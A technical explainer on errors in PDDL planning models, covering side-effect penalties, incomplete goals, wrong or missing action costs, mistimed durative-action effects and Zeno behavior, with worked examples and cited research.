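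The count also covers only changes that the model predicts. The correct 8-action parcel swap has two side effects, since each parcel leaves its old town. If "load" is missing its delete effect, the model also keeps both parcels in their old towns, and the count falls to zero. Given both versions of "load", a planner minimizing the count would prefer the faulty one. Changes that the model's vocabulary can't express don't affect the count, so it can't help a planner choose between a plan that causes them and one that doesn't.

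Klassen and colleagues quote a warning from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) that an agent penalized for distance from the initial state would resist changes made by nature or by other agents. This objection applies less to classical planning, where only the plan changes the state. The problem appears only when someone uses the plan in a world where other things also cause changes.

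### What other agents can still do

Klassen and colleagues also propose judging a change by what it prevents other agents from doing. A plan has a *goal side effect* on another agent if that agent could reach some goal from the initial state but can't reach it from the plan's final state. It has a *policy side effect* if the agent can no longer reach the goal by following a particular policy, a rule for what to do in each state. A plan that blocks a goal blocks every policy for reaching it, but a plan can also block one policy while the goal stays reachable by another.

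The modeler has to list the goals other agents might have and give each a weight. The planner then minimizes the total weight of the goals it blocks. If each weight is the probability that the next agent to act will have that goal, the best plan maximizes the chance that this agent can still achieve its goal.

In the rewritten task for goals, a "clone" action saves a copy of the state after the robot reaches its own goal. The planner then acts for each of the other agents, returning to the saved state before each attempt, and incurs a penalty equal to the weight of any goal it doesn't reach. It thus solves the original problem and the other agents' problems together. In their technical appendix, Klassen and colleagues prove that the optimal solutions to this task correspond exactly to the plans with the lowest scores.

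The main example is the Canadian wildlife domain, in which a robot truck crosses a grid to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil on every cell it touches, and animals can't enter oily cells, but it can clean up to three of them. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The ordinary plan changes 17 facts outside the truck's goal and blocks all three animal goals. Minimizing changed facts reduces the number to 13 but still blocks all three goals, because every clean cell counts equally, wherever it is. A plan chosen to preserve the animals' goals blocks only one of them.

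Klassen and colleagues also adapted three standard domains, about aircraft, storage hoists and floor-painting robots. Adding up their published results for the ten distinct problems gives these totals, with a dash where they report no figure:

| What the planner minimizes | Changed facts | Policies blocked, of 52 | Goals blocked, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing beyond the ordinary plan | 77 | 40 | 6 |
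| changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| blocked policies | – | 11 | – |
| blocked goals | – | – | 1 |

Minimizing the number of changed facts helped a little overall but did harm in one floor-painting problem. The new plan changed 2 facts instead of 6, but it blocked another robot's goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Klassen and colleagues caution that the results depend heavily on the details of each domain, and ten problems are too few to predict how often such harm would occur.

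Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while planning to preserve goals took between 14 and 97 seconds, not counting the time to rewrite the task. Irrelevant objects made the rewriting much slower. When Klassen and colleagues tripled the number of non-agent objects in one storage problem, rewriting it took about 50 seconds instead of 1.

The method considers only one later goal at a time, pursued after the robot has finished, not a series of later goals or agents acting at the same time. It also depends on which goals are listed, since a robot may cause additional disruption to keep those goals reachable and thereby block unlisted ones. The robot can protect a vase only if the model can represent that the vase is broken.

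### Goals for a model that someone else built

Classical planning research paid little attention to side effects for a long time. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) attribute this to how people usually build planning tasks. The same person writes the model and the goal by hand, includes only the facts that matter for the job, and says in the goal which of them should change. The goal therefore fits the model, though the model may still be wrong about the world.

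This fit is weaker if a program learns the model from data and somebody else writes the goal. The position paper lists six situations that can produce an incomplete goal, and argues that learned models make some of them more likely. They correspond to the softbot's three problems as follows:

| Situation | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person doesn't realize that the change can happen in the world | unforbidden change |
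| The person misunderstands a predicate, such as how little an object must be to count as "small" | unforbidden change, or a wrong goal |
| The person doesn't know that the model has a predicate for the change | unforbidden change |
| The model has no predicate for the change | missing vocabulary |
| The model wrongly shows the change as impossible, and the person relies on this | omitted effect |
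| The person expects the planner to apply common sense, such as not injuring people | unforbidden change |

In four of the six situations, the model may well predict the damage, so a planner could use it to warn the user. A learned model may be better for this than a handwritten one, because it can have a large vocabulary that covers more than one job. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise therefore want learning programs to record more of an action's effects than any single goal requires. They also suggest monitoring side effects while a plan runs and creating benchmarks for side effects, since standard planning competitions assume that every goal is complete.

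Later work tries to involve the user. *Reducing Human-Robot Goal State Divergence with Environment Design* (Sikes, Keren and Sreedharan, 2024) compares the robot's final state with the one the user expected. Unlike counting changes from the initial state, this wouldn't penalize a plan for making a backup that the user expected, but it requires finding out what the user expected. *Use of Minimal Abstraction to Address Goal Underspecification* (Hopkins, 2026) looks for the least detailed description of the task that still lets the user understand the side effects that the goal may make unavoidable. The user can then decide which ones are acceptable before the robot acts.

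Users who notice a problem still have to get the correction into the planning model. Burns, Hughes and Sycara (2024), in *Aligning LLM+PDDL Symbolic Plans with Human Objective Specifications through Evolutionary Algorithm Guidance*, had GPT-4, now an old language model, translate remarks about a plan into PDDL constraints. The task was to clear a waterway after a disaster. Only 32.49% of the resulting plans satisfied the remark, rising to 47.65% when a second program searched for better translations. In one example, the system translated "Don't remove any underwater debris" into separate constraints for two named pieces. These would not protect a third piece in the next problem file, whereas a dont-disturb constraint with a variable would.

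All these methods work only if the model can represent the damage or a person supplies the missing knowledge. The position paper mentions a 2012 proposal by Nguyen, Do and colleagues to generate several different plans and let the user choose one. This takes more of the user's time and requires them to recognize the danger from a list of actions. But a user who knows that paper.tex is irreplaceable can reject a plan that deletes it, even if the model has no predicate for backups.

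## Errors in action costs and metrics

Preconditions, effects and goals determine which plans are legal, while costs determine which legal plan counts as best. *On Learning Action Costs from Input Plans* (Morales, Pozanco and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes a plan's validity from its quality. A wrong cost never changes which plans are legal, so checking whether the model accepts valid plans and rejects invalid ones can't reveal the error. The truck can carry out every step of the resulting plan and deliver the parcels, but the delivery may cost far more than it should.

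### How PDDL expresses costs

Suppose that in the delivery task the road between A and B costs 5 to drive, the road between B and C costs 7, and each load or unload costs 1. The author adds these lines:

```
; in the effects of drive
(increase (total-cost) (distance ?from ?to))

; in the effects of load and of unload
(increase (total-cost) 1)

; in the initial state
(= (total-cost) 0)
(= (distance A B) 5)   (= (distance B A) 5)
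(= (distance B C) 7)   (= (distance C B) 7)

; after the goal
(:metric minimize (total-cost))
```

The correct 8-action plan loads or unloads four times and drives each road twice, so it costs 4 + 2 × (5 + 7) = 28.

The organizers of the IPC-2008 planning competition defined this notation, a restricted part of PDDL, for planners that don't support numbers in general. An action can only increase the total cost by a non-negative amount, and the only objective is to minimize that total. An action without an "increase" line adds nothing to the total, so its cost is zero. PDDL has no way to distinguish an action meant to have zero cost from one whose cost the author forgot.

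Fox and Long made the metric an optional part of the problem file, and they note that a planner may ignore it while searching and use it only to score the finished plan. If the problem file has no metric line, Fast Downward gives every action a cost of 1, even if the action specifies a different cost. An action with no cost line costs 0 if the problem file has a metric line and 1 if it doesn't.

The *MinimizeActionCosts* metric in Unified Planning, a Python library for writing planning tasks, is stricter about missing costs. The modeler must give every action a cost or set an explicit default. Otherwise the missing cost is invalid, so an action doesn't become free because the modeler forgot to set its cost.

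### The ferry with no price

Suppose there is also a ferry between A and C that charges 30 each way. The author copies "drive", replaces the road with a ferry link, and deletes the distance line because there is no road to measure, but forgets to add the fare.

The best plan in this model loads p2, takes the ferry to C, unloads p2, loads p1, takes the ferry back and unloads p1. The planner reports a cost of 4. The company pays 4 for handling and 60 for the ferry, or 64 in total, more than twice the cost of going by road.

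If the author had included the fare, the planner would have chosen the road, which costs 12 each way. Any fare above 12 gives the correct plan, so typing 13 instead of 30 would be a dormant error. The table shows how this and other mistakes affect the parcel swap. Where several plans tie for the lowest cost in the model, the table describes the shortest.

| Mistake | Route | Cost in the model | True cost |
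|---|---|---|---|
| none | road | 28 | 28 |
| ferry has no cost line | ferry | 4 | 64 |
| ferry costs 3 instead of 30 | ferry | 10 | 64 |
| ferry costs 13 instead of 30 | road | 28 | 28 |
| ferry in euros, everything else in cents | ferry | 460 | 6,400 |
| ferry in cents, everything else in euros | road | 28 | 28 |
| "drive" charges the distance from a town to itself | road | 4 | 28 |
| metric counts only fuel | ferry | 0 | 64 |
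| no metric line | ferry | 6 | 64 |

Mixing units can make the ferry look too cheap or too expensive. If its fare is entered as 30 euros and every other cost is in cents, the planner takes the ferry when it should go by road. If the fare is entered as 3,000 cents and every other cost is in euros, the planner correctly goes by road, and the error causes harm only on tasks where the ferry is the better choice. Reviewers are more likely to notice an underpriced action because it tends to appear in plans, whereas an overpriced one tends to be left out.

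A cost attached to the wrong parameter can be equally hard to see. If the author writes (distance ?from ?from) in "drive", and a script has set the distance from each town to itself to 0, every drive action costs 0. The planner still finds the right route in this case, but only because the ferry costs 30. It would also accept any detour by road. Writing (distance ?to ?from) makes no difference as long as every road costs the same in both directions.

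The error in the fuel row can occur even when every number in the model is correct. The truck burns no fuel on the ferry, so a metric that counts only fuel adds nothing for the crossing. To include another quantity in the metric, the modeler has to make the actions track it, which Fox and Long call instrumenting it. In their example, the planner can minimize fuel but not distance, because no action records distance. Adding distance requires editing the domain file, while changing the weights of quantities already recorded requires editing only the problem file.

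If the metric line is missing, Fast Downward looks for the plan with the fewest actions, so it returns the same 6-action ferry plan even if all the costs are right. The reported cost of 6 is a clue to this error because it equals the number of actions.

### Free actions and padded plans

If the ferry is free in the model, the truck can cross and return any number of times without raising the plan's modeled cost. The task therefore has infinitely many optimal plans, all with a reported cost of 4, but each unnecessary round trip adds 60 to the real cost.

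Many planners discard any path that returns to an earlier state, which rules out the simplest kind of padding. But a plan can be wasteful without repeating a state. The truck can cross to C empty, load p1, return to A, load p2, cross to C, unload p2, return to A and unload p1. This plan makes four crossings without repeating a state. Its cost in the model is also 4, but its true cost is 124.

A zero cost can also be deliberate. Speck (2022), in *Symbolic Search for Optimal Planning with Expressive Extensions*, describes a Mars rover that carries a drone. Launching and landing the drone each cost 5, taking a picture costs 2, and flying costs 1 per cell, but driving the rover is free. The planner uses the rover for as much of the journey as it can, which may be what the modeler wants if the drone's battery is the scarce resource. However, the rover's route can be any length, because driving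 adds nothing to the plan's cost.

Katz, Röger and Helmert (2022), in *On Producing Shortest Cost-Optimal Plans*, show how to get the shortest of the cheapest plans from an ordinary optimal planner. For integer costs, they replace the cost of each action *a* by

cost<sub>*M*</sub>(*a*) = *M* · cost(*a*) + 1,

where *M* is a whole number larger than the length of the plan sought. The extra 1 per action breaks ties in favor of shorter plans, but it adds up to less than *M* over the whole plan, so it can't outweigh a difference in the original costs. With *M* = 100, the two-crossing ferry plan costs 406, the four-crossing plan 408 and the road plan 2,808.

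The method removes the unnecessary crossings but still selects the ferry. The plan is tidier, but the missing cost is harder for a reviewer to notice, because a truck shuttling back and forth for no reason is an obvious sign of it.

Morales and colleagues prove that if every action costs at least 1, a plan with redundant actions can never be optimal, because removing them gives a lower-cost plan. Their example is a Blocks World plan that begins by taking block D off block C, although the goal concerns only A and B. By the same reasoning, if no action has a negative cost and an optimal planner returns a plan that still reaches the goal after a reviewer removes some actions, all the removed actions must have zero cost in the model. The reviewer should try removing groups as well as single actions, since an unnecessary outward crossing usually comes with a return. This test misses the four-crossing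 plan above, because the truck needs every crossing in that order of loading and unloading.

### When no best plan exists

A negative cost can leave a task with legal plans but no optimal one. Suppose a modeler enters the ferry fare as −30, thinking of money leaving an account. The 6-action plan then costs 4 − 60 = −56, one more round trip brings it to −116, and another to −176. For every plan, there is a longer one with a lower cost. Writing "maximize" instead of "minimize" creates the same problem with positive costs, since the truck can always drive another lap to increase the total.

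A less obvious mistake is to use negative costs as rewards. If the company earns 3 for each delivery, the author might give "unload" a cost of −3 and keep the cost of "load" at 1. The truck can then repeatedly load p2 at A and unload it there, for a profit of 2 each time. In the competition's other format, net benefit, each goal has a utility, and the planner maximizes the utility of the achieved goals minus the total cost. The utility depends on a parcel's final location, so loading and unloading it repeatedly earns nothing.

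A solvable classical task with fixed costs has no optimal plan if and only if the planner can reach a cycle of actions with negative total cost and still reach the goal afterwards. Otherwise, removing cycles from a plan never raises its cost, and only finitely many plans have no cycles, so one of them is optimal. Nonnegative costs therefore guarantee an optimal plan for any solvable task, which is one advantage of the 2008 restrictions. Fast Downward's developers added a check for negative numbers in 2010.

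Fox and Long's full language permits other metrics. In their example, a planner maximizes the fuel left in the vehicles' tanks, and the domain's author adds a refueling action. The planner can then raise the score by refueling vehicles that already have enough fuel for the journey. If the fuel comes from a finite reservoir, the planner may use up an irreplaceable supply merely to improve the score. If neither the supply nor the tanks have a limit, the score can grow without limit. Fox and Long call such a problem "ill-defined" because no optimal plan exists.

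They also warn that no program can always determine whether a problem is ill-defined. Citing work by Malte Helmert, they explain that adding numeric variables makes planning undecidable, and that determining whether a metric has a best value is at least as hard. In a classical task with fixed costs, a program could in principle search the finite set of states for negative cycles. A modeler who uses numeric variables has to look for unlimited gains by hand, starting with any repeatable action that improves the metric.

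### Correct costs that make planning slow

Even accurate action costs can slow a planner's search when some actions cost far more than others, a problem Cushing, Benton and Kambhampati (2011) examine in *Cost Based Satisficing Search Considered Harmful*. A planner that always extends the lowest-cost partial plan may try an enormous number of useless low-cost actions before it considers a high-cost action that it needs.

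Their simplest example is a counter that starts at 0 and wraps around when it passes its limit. In a 10-bit version, which counts from 0 to 1,023, the goal is to reach 1,022. Adding or subtracting 1 costs 1, unless the counter wraps around, which costs 512. Subtracting twice reaches the goal at a cost of 513, while adding 1,022 times costs 1,022. A search guided by cost tries more than 500 additions before it continues from the first subtraction, whereas one guided by the number of actions finds the two-step plan almost at once.

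Cushing and colleagues show that the time to find the optimal plan can grow as *b*<sup>*d*/ε</sup>, where *b* is the number of choices at each step, *d* is the number of actions in the plan, and ε is the lowest action cost divided by the highest. In a travel problem where boarding a passenger costs about a cent and flying a plane costs hundreds of dollars, they put 1/ε at about 10,000. The planner can spend all its time considering ways to move passengers on and off parked planes.

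They tested this by comparing LAMA, a leading planner from the 2008 competition, with a version that searched by plan length but still used the true costs to discard higher-cost plans than the best one so far. The scores below measure plan quality, and higher is better.

| Domain | Search by cost | Search by length |
|---|---|---|
| Rendezvous (air travel) | 70.8% | 83.0% |
| Elevators | 79.2% | 93.6% |
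| Woodworking | 76.6% | 64.1% |

The researchers chose Woodworking as a likely counterexample because its costs vary less. The effect on LAMA was also milder than the theory predicts, which they attribute to other features of the planner that delay the problem. Three domains are too few to show how common the problem is, but the counterexample makes the mechanism clear.

This is a problem of search time. If the planner proves a plan optimal, that plan still has the lowest cost in the model, so slow planning isn't evidence of a wrong cost. But an author who tries to speed up planning by making the costs more equal can introduce an error. Rounding can also introduce errors, because Fast Downward accepts only whole numbers as costs. If loading a parcel costs 0.40 and the author rounds it to 0, loading adds nothing to the plan's cost. Multiplying every cost by 100 would keep the proportions right.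 Searching by plan length, as the modified LAMA does, leaves the costs in the model unchanged.

### What a returned plan reveals about costs

When the ferry is free, an optimal planner must return a plan that uses only the ferry, because every plan that uses a road costs more than 4 in the model. The error therefore appears on the first run, whereas a satisficing planner might have stopped at the road plan. Optimal planners are more reliable for finding actions whose costs are set too low, provided the task lets the planner use those actions.

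A poor plan from a satisficing planner is also hard to interpret. In the online question *metric total cost not minimized with metric ff*, a programmer describes two actions that are identical except that one costs 1 and the other 5. The planner Metric-FF chose the action that costs 5, although the problem file specified minimizing total cost. When the programmer swapped the order of the two actions in the domain file, Metric-FF chose the one that costs 1. The costs were correct, and the planner had apparently taken the first action listed.

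A reviewer can independently add up a plan's cost using the action costs in the model. This checks the arithmetic, which can be wrong even in careful work. For the Mars rover, Speck gives the optimal plan's cost as 5 + 5 + 2 · 2 + 8 = 24, but the sum is 22. The check doesn't show whether the costs themselves are correct, so for the free ferry it only confirms the total of 4.

Recalculating the plan's cost with prices from outside the model, such as the ferry company's fares, gives 64 instead of 4. The difference of 60 is the fare for two crossings, so the reviewer knows which action to correct. But this check covers only the actions in the returned plan. To find an overpriced action, the reviewer must also price a plan that the planner rejected. If the ferry's true fare were 10 and the author had typed 100, the planner would return the road plan, and its cost of 28 would pass the check. The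 reviewer would find the error only by also pricing the ferry plan, which really costs 24.

Records of what people do can suggest which plans to compare. Morales and colleagues describe a program that changes existing costs as little as possible so that as many observed plans as possible become optimal. This can correct the ranking of plans without recovering the true prices. If drivers always take the road, their plans show only that the ferry should cost at least as much as the road, so a fare of 12 would explain their choice as well as the true fare of 30. If the cost of the road later rose to 20 each way, a planner using the fare of 12 would again send the truck by ferry.

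## Durative actions with conditions or effects at the wrong time

In the models so far, every action happens in a single step, so the author specifies only what it requires and what it changes. When actions take time, the author must also specify when each condition has to hold and when each effect occurs. For example, a plane flying from A to B leaves A at takeoff. If the model removes it from A only at landing, other actions can use the plane at A while it is in the air. Such overlaps can shorten the plan, so a planner that minimizes total time favors them, just as a planner that minimizes cost favors a ferry modeled without a fare.

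In PDDL2.1, the PDDL extension that Fox and Long defined for a 2002 planning competition, a *durative action* is an action with a duration. The modeler must assign a time to each of its conditions and effects.

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| condition "at start" | must hold just before the action starts |
| condition "over all" | must hold between the start and the end, but not at either of those two instants |
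| condition "at end" | must hold just before the action ends |
| effect "at start" | changes a fact at the moment the action starts |
| effect "at end" | changes a fact at the moment the action ends |

To decide whether a timed plan is legal, Fox and Long split each durative action into a start event and an end event, which are instantaneous and work like classical actions. They order the events by time and check the over-all conditions of every running action halfway between each pair of neighboring times. One check per gap is enough because facts change only at events. Long and Fox (2003), in *Exploiting a Graphplan Framework in Temporal Planning*, apply this to an action for leaving an aircraft. The start event takes the passenger out of the aircraft, the check requires the aircraft to be in the city, and the end event puts the passenger in the city.

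### Boarding a plane in flight

Suppose a passenger, Ann, and a jet are both at airport A. Boarding takes 30 minutes and the flight to B takes 60. The goal is that Ann is aboard and the jet is at B. A correct model has these two actions:

```
(:durative-action board
  :parameters (?x - person ?p - plane ?a - airport)
  :duration (= ?duration 30)
  :condition (and (at start (at ?x ?a))
                  (at start (at ?p ?a))
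                  (over all (at ?p ?a)))
  :effect (and (at start (not (at ?x ?a)))
               (at end (aboard ?x ?p))))

(:durative-action fly
  :parameters (?p - plane ?from ?to - airport)
  :duration (= ?duration 60)
  :condition (at start (at ?p ?from))
  :effect (and (at start (not (at ?p ?from)))
               (at end (at ?p ?to))))
```

The fastest plan takes 90 minutes. Each line gives the starting minute, the action and, in brackets, the duration.

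```
 0: (board ann jet A)  [30]
30: (fly jet A B)      [60]
```

(PDDL2.1 requires the first action to start just after time 0, so a real plan would shift every time slightly.)

Now suppose the author writes (at end (not (at ?p ?from))) in "fly". The jet then counts as being at A until it lands, and the fastest plan takes 60 minutes:

```
 0: (fly jet A B)      [60]
 0: (board ann jet A)  [30]
```

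Ann boards during the first half of the flight. She could also start boarding at minute 30, over the middle of the route, without making the plan take longer.

The over-all condition in "board" is correct, but it can't prevent this. If boarding starts at minute 0 and the flight at minute 5, the events are at minutes 0, 5, 30 and 65, so the condition is checked at minutes 2.5 and 17.5. Both checks pass if "fly" deletes the jet's location at the end, whereas deleting it at the start makes the second check fail and the plan illegal.

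This mistake is easy to make because in the classical "drive" action, the truck leaves one town and reaches the next in the same step. A modeler adding durations may therefore put both effects at the end. The result also looks tidier, because a jet on a one-hour flight is always at exactly one airport, whereas in the correct model it is at none during the flight.

A modeler can also introduce this error while fixing a condition that is too restrictive. If "fly" requires the jet to be at ?from over all but deletes that fact at the start, the action violates its own condition and the jet can never fly. Moving the delete effect to the end makes the task solvable again, but it also lets passengers board in the air.

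The late delete effect also lets the jet take off twice:

```
 0: (fly jet A B)  [60]
 0: (fly jet A C)  [60]
```

After an hour the jet is at both B and C.

The same pattern occurs in a published example. Abdulaziz and Koller (2022), in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*, illustrate their definitions with passengers and elevators. Their action for entering an elevator deletes the passenger's floor only at the end. If two elevators are open on the same floor, a passenger can therefore enter both at once. Closing a door likewise deletes "door open" only at the end. In their printed plan, a passenger enters from time 2 to time 3, and the door closes from 3 to 4. But their model also permits this:

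```
 2: (enter p1 e0 f0)  [1]
 2: (close e0)        [1]
```

The passenger walks in while the door is closing, which makes the plan one time unit shorter. This does not affect their results, which are about the meaning of plans.

### Events that may not coincide

PDDL2.1 does forbid some combinations of events. Under Fox and Long's rule, two events *a* and *b* interfere if at least one of these is true:

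- One requires a fact that the other adds or deletes. In symbols, Pre(*a*) ∩ (Add(*b*) ∪ Del(*b*)) ≠ ∅, or the same with *a* and *b* exchanged.
- One adds a fact that the other deletes, so Add(*a*) ∩ Del(*b*) ≠ ∅ or the reverse.
- One reads a number that the other changes.
- Both change the same number, unless both only add to it or subtract from it.

Interfering events can't happen at the same instant, so the planner has to leave a small gap between them. The plans below use a gap of 0.01. Fox and Long call this rule "no moving targets" and compare it to a lock on shared computer memory. They made it strict so that a program can check it quickly. If one event requires "*p* or *q*" and another deletes *p*, the two count as interfering even when *q* is true and the deletion would be harmless.

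Fox and Long's formula for simultaneous changes to a number is looser than their explanation of it. They explain that both changes must be additive, but the formula requires only one to be, because it uses the union of the sets of numbers that each action changes additively instead of the intersection. The formula therefore allows one action to set a number to 0 while another adds 5, which gives 0 or 5 depending on the order. Software that implements the formula will accept some plans that software based on the explanation rejects.

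The rule compares single instants, not whole actions. If Ann boards from minute 10 to minute 40 of the flight, her boarding neither starts nor ends at takeoff or landing, so the two actions don't interfere. Two deletions of the same fact don't interfere either, which is why the jet can complete both of its flights at minute 60.

Long and Fox describe TGP, a planner with a much stronger rule, under which an action locks every fact it changes for its whole duration. This would stop Ann from boarding during the flight, because flying changes the jet's location and boarding depends on it. But TGP's actions have no effects at their start, so its models can't describe light that lasts exactly as long as a match burns, and someone who wants to change a fuse by matchlight would have no plan. PDDL2.1 can express this, but the modeler has to rule out unintended overlaps.

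Numbers can also go wrong between the two ends of an action. Fox and Long describe heating a pan of water, where the action computes its duration from the temperature at the start and sets the temperature to 100 degrees at the end. Suppose the water starts at 20 degrees and warms by 10 degrees a minute:

```
 0: (heat-water pan)      [8]
 4: (add-cold-water pan)  [1]
```

The water is at 100 degrees after 8 minutes, no matter how much cold water was added. No events coincide, so the plan is legal. Fox and Long leave it to the modeler to prevent this, because they didn't want to ban all such overlaps when some are correct. For example, a check may take three days to clear, and the account holder should be able to use the account in the meantime.

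### Conditions that hold only when the planner tests them

If "board" requires the jet to be at A only at the start, even the correct "fly" can't save the model:

```
 0:    (board ann jet A)  [30]
 0.01: (fly jet A B)      [60]
```

Boarding requires a fact that takeoff deletes, so the two actions cannot start at the same time, and the planner starts takeoff 0.01 minutes (0.6 seconds) after boarding. The jet then leaves while Ann is still boarding, and after 30 minutes she counts as aboard.

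A missing over-all condition is not always a mistake, because an author sometimes wants the condition to lapse partway through the action. In Fox and Long's "load-truck" action, a crane must hold the cargo at the end, but not throughout. The crane can put the cargo down, do something else and pick it up again before the loading finishes. A reviewer has to know what the real crane does to tell whether the omission is deliberate.

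The opposite mistake is to use only an over-all condition. This condition doesn't cover the instant at which the action starts, so the action's own start, or another event at the same instant, can make it true. Suppose a generator has an over-all condition that fuel is flowing, and a pump has an over-all condition that the power is on. Starting the generator turns the power on, and starting the pump makes the fuel flow. If both start at the same instant, each satisfies the other's condition, even though both were off and there is no other source of power or fuel.

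```
 0: (run-generator)  [60]
 0: (run-pump)       [60]
```

Each machine supplies what the other needs from the first instant, so every check passes, even though in reality neither machine could have started. If the model also requires each condition at the start, the task has no plan, which is the correct result.

To require a fact throughout an action, including both ends, a modeler must write three conditions, labeled "at start", "over all" and "at end". Fox and Long considered making "over all" include the ends but decided against it, because some actions need the fact only in between. For example, a truck has to stay in place during loading, but it can drive off at the instant the loading ends.

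The planner uses the same freedom in the flight plan, where the jet takes off exactly when Ann finishes boarding. If boarding runs a few seconds late, she is still on the stairs at takeoff. Requiring the jet to be at A at the end of boarding would force a gap before takeoff, but the planner would make it as short as the rules allow. An airline that needs five minutes between boarding and takeoff has to include them in the model, for instance by making boarding longer.

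### Resources released too early

Many actions occupy a resource, such as a tool or a worker's hands, while they run. Modelers usually represent this by deleting a fact like "hand free" at the start and adding it back at the end. If they add it back at the start instead, the resource stays free in the model while the action runs.

Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, use an example in which someone has to mend three fuses in a dark cellar. The only match burns for 5 seconds, each fuse takes 2 seconds, and the person has one free hand. Mending all three takes at least 6 seconds, so the task has no plan. If mending releases the hand at the start, the planner finds one:

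```
 0:    (light-match m)  [5]
 0:    (mend-fuse f1)   [2]
 0.01: (mend-fuse f2)   [2]
 0.02: (mend-fuse f3)   [2]
```

Starting to mend a fuse requires "hand free" and both deletes and adds it. An add effect overrides a delete effect in the same event, so the hand stays free. The planner therefore has the person mend three fuses at once with one hand. It spaces the three starts 0.01 seconds apart because they interfere with one another.

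Fox and Long's own "load-truck" action has a similar omission, since it requires the crane to be empty at the start but never deletes that fact. Each loading takes 5 time units, so one crane should need 50 to load ten crates. As printed, the action lets one crane load all ten in 5 units, because the ten start events only read the fact and don't interfere with each other. The caption assumes "no capacity constraints", which may be meant to cover the crane as well as the truck, but then the requirement has no effect unless another action makes the crane non-empty.

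For quantities such as fuel or energy, Fox and Long recommend *conservative* updates. An action should subtract what it uses at the start and add what it produces at the end, even if the real change is gradual. Suppose a rover has an empty battery, recharging takes 60 minutes and supplies 10 units of energy, and digging takes 20 minutes and uses 10 units. Modeled conservatively, the digging starts after the recharging and the plan takes about 80 minutes. If the author adds the energy at the start, the plan takes 60:

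```
 0:    (recharge rover)  [60]
 0.01: (dig rover)       [20]
```

The rover finishes digging when it has collected only about a third of the energy it used.

A model of a battery with limited capacity must track free space as well as energy. Digging uses energy at the start and frees space at the end, while recharging takes up space at the start and supplies energy at the end. A model that tracks only energy and subtracts it at the start has the opposite error, because the battery appears to have room for new charge as soon as digging begins, when most of the old charge is still in it.

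These rules don't apply to every effect, so the modeler has to decide when each fact becomes true in the world. For example, a match gives light from the moment it ignites, so the action for burning a match should add "light" at the start and delete it at the end.

### An action that overlaps a second copy of itself

PDDL2.1 lets a plan start an action again while the first copy is still running. Fox and Long's "recharge" action for a rover adds energy at its end, in proportion to its duration. The action requires the rover to be in the sun at the start and to stay in place throughout, but it doesn't mark the rover as already charging.

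Suppose one recharge takes 60 minutes and supplies 50 units, and a 30-minute drive needs 100. The rover should charge twice and then drive, which takes about 150 minutes. With overlapping copies it takes about 90:

```
 0:     (recharge rover w1)     [60]
 0.01:  (recharge rover w1)     [60]
 60.02: (navigate rover w1 w2)  [30]
```

With a third copy, the rover would gain 150 units in the same hour. The copies must start at slightly different times because Fox and Long treat the events at one instant as a set, so two identical copies that started together would count as one.

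Adding another fact that works as a lock, such as "rover idle", fixes this. Recharging requires the fact at the start, deletes it immediately and adds it back at the end. The second copy then can't start at minute 0.01, because the rover isn't idle.

Wang and Abdulaziz instead ban self-overlap in their definition of a valid plan, mainly because this makes planning problems easier to solve. Two copies of an action with the same objects may not overlap or even touch at their ends. This rules out the double recharge, but it doesn't replace a lock. The three fuse repairs above could still overlap, because each has a different fuse as its object and so counts as a different action. If "recharge" had a parameter for the cable, the rover could again charge twice at once by using two cables.

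### Validators and the meaning of a timed plan

Because of the ban on self-overlap, two correct programs can give different results for the same files. The double recharge is legal under Fox and Long's definitions, but Wang and Abdulaziz's program, which certifies that a task has no plan, would not count it. The program can therefore certify a task as unsolvable when only overlapping copies of an action would solve it. Wang and Abdulaziz list the ban among their assumptions, and it is usually an advantage for this purpose, since such plans tend to be unintended. They also forbid two simultaneous additions to the same number, which Fox and Long allow.

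Abdulaziz and Koller examined whether validators follow the definitions. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) had warned that the optimized C++ code of VAL, the standard validator, might not implement the intended meaning of PDDL exactly. Abdulaziz and Koller wrote a shorter definition of legal timed plans in Isabelle/HOL, a program for checking mathematical proofs. They proved it equivalent to one close to Fox and Long's, and proved that their own validator implements it.

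They ran both validators on plans that two planners produced for domains from the 2014 planning competition. The validators agreed on every plan, so the experiment found no error in VAL. The verified validator was slower but never took more than a second. The agreement is weaker evidence that VAL handles unusual plans correctly, since planners may rarely produce the kinds of overlap that would make the validators disagree.

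The one reported difference between VAL and the verified validator is how they treat the gap between interfering events. VAL has an adjustable minimum gap and rejects otherwise valid plans if it is set too high, while the verified validator accepts any gap above zero. With a minimum of 0.1 minutes, for example, VAL would reject a plan that leaves 0.01 minutes between two interfering events. The model's author could mistake this rejection for a modeling error.

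A verified validator would still accept the plan in which Ann boards during the flight, because the flawed model allows it. To find the error, the modeler has to examine the model itself. In *Validating Domains and Plans for Temporal Planning via Encoding into Infinite-State Linear Temporal Logic*, Cimatti and colleagues (2017) translate models written in ANML, another planning language, into logical formulas so that a verification program can check their properties. A modeler could use this approach to check whether anyone can board a plane that has taken off. The check has to refer to the flight itself rather than the jet's location, because the flawed model still places the jet at A during the flight.

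## Zeno behavior and other numeric loopholes

The temporal models so far fixed how long each action takes. PDDL2.1 also lets a modeler give a range and leave the choice to the planner. Fox and Long do this for a match that burns for less than 5 time units, so that someone can put it out early. If the range has no lower limit, the planner can make the action almost instantaneous. This does little harm with a match but a lot when an action brings the same benefit however short it is.

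Suppose one action takes 1/2 minute, the next 1/4, the next 1/8, and so on. The first *k* actions take 1 − 1/2<sup>*k*</sup> minutes in total, so infinitely many fit into one minute. *Zeno behavior* means infinitely many actions or events within a finite time. The name refers to the ancient philosopher Zeno of Elea, who argued that a runner never reaches the finish line because the runner must first cover half the distance, then half of what remains, and so on. Vašíček, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *On Zeno-like Behaviors in the Event Calculus with Goal-directed Answer Set Programming*, point out that real physical systems don't behave this way and that the problem comes from abstractions in the model. (ZENO, a 1994 planner by Penberthy and Weld, shares only the name.)

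### A charger with no minimum time

Consider again the rover that has an empty battery and needs 10 units of energy for 20 minutes of digging, a job that takes about 80 minutes in a correct model. The real charger takes 6 minutes per unit, but the author writes this as an upper limit:

```
(:durative-action charge
  :parameters (?r - rover)
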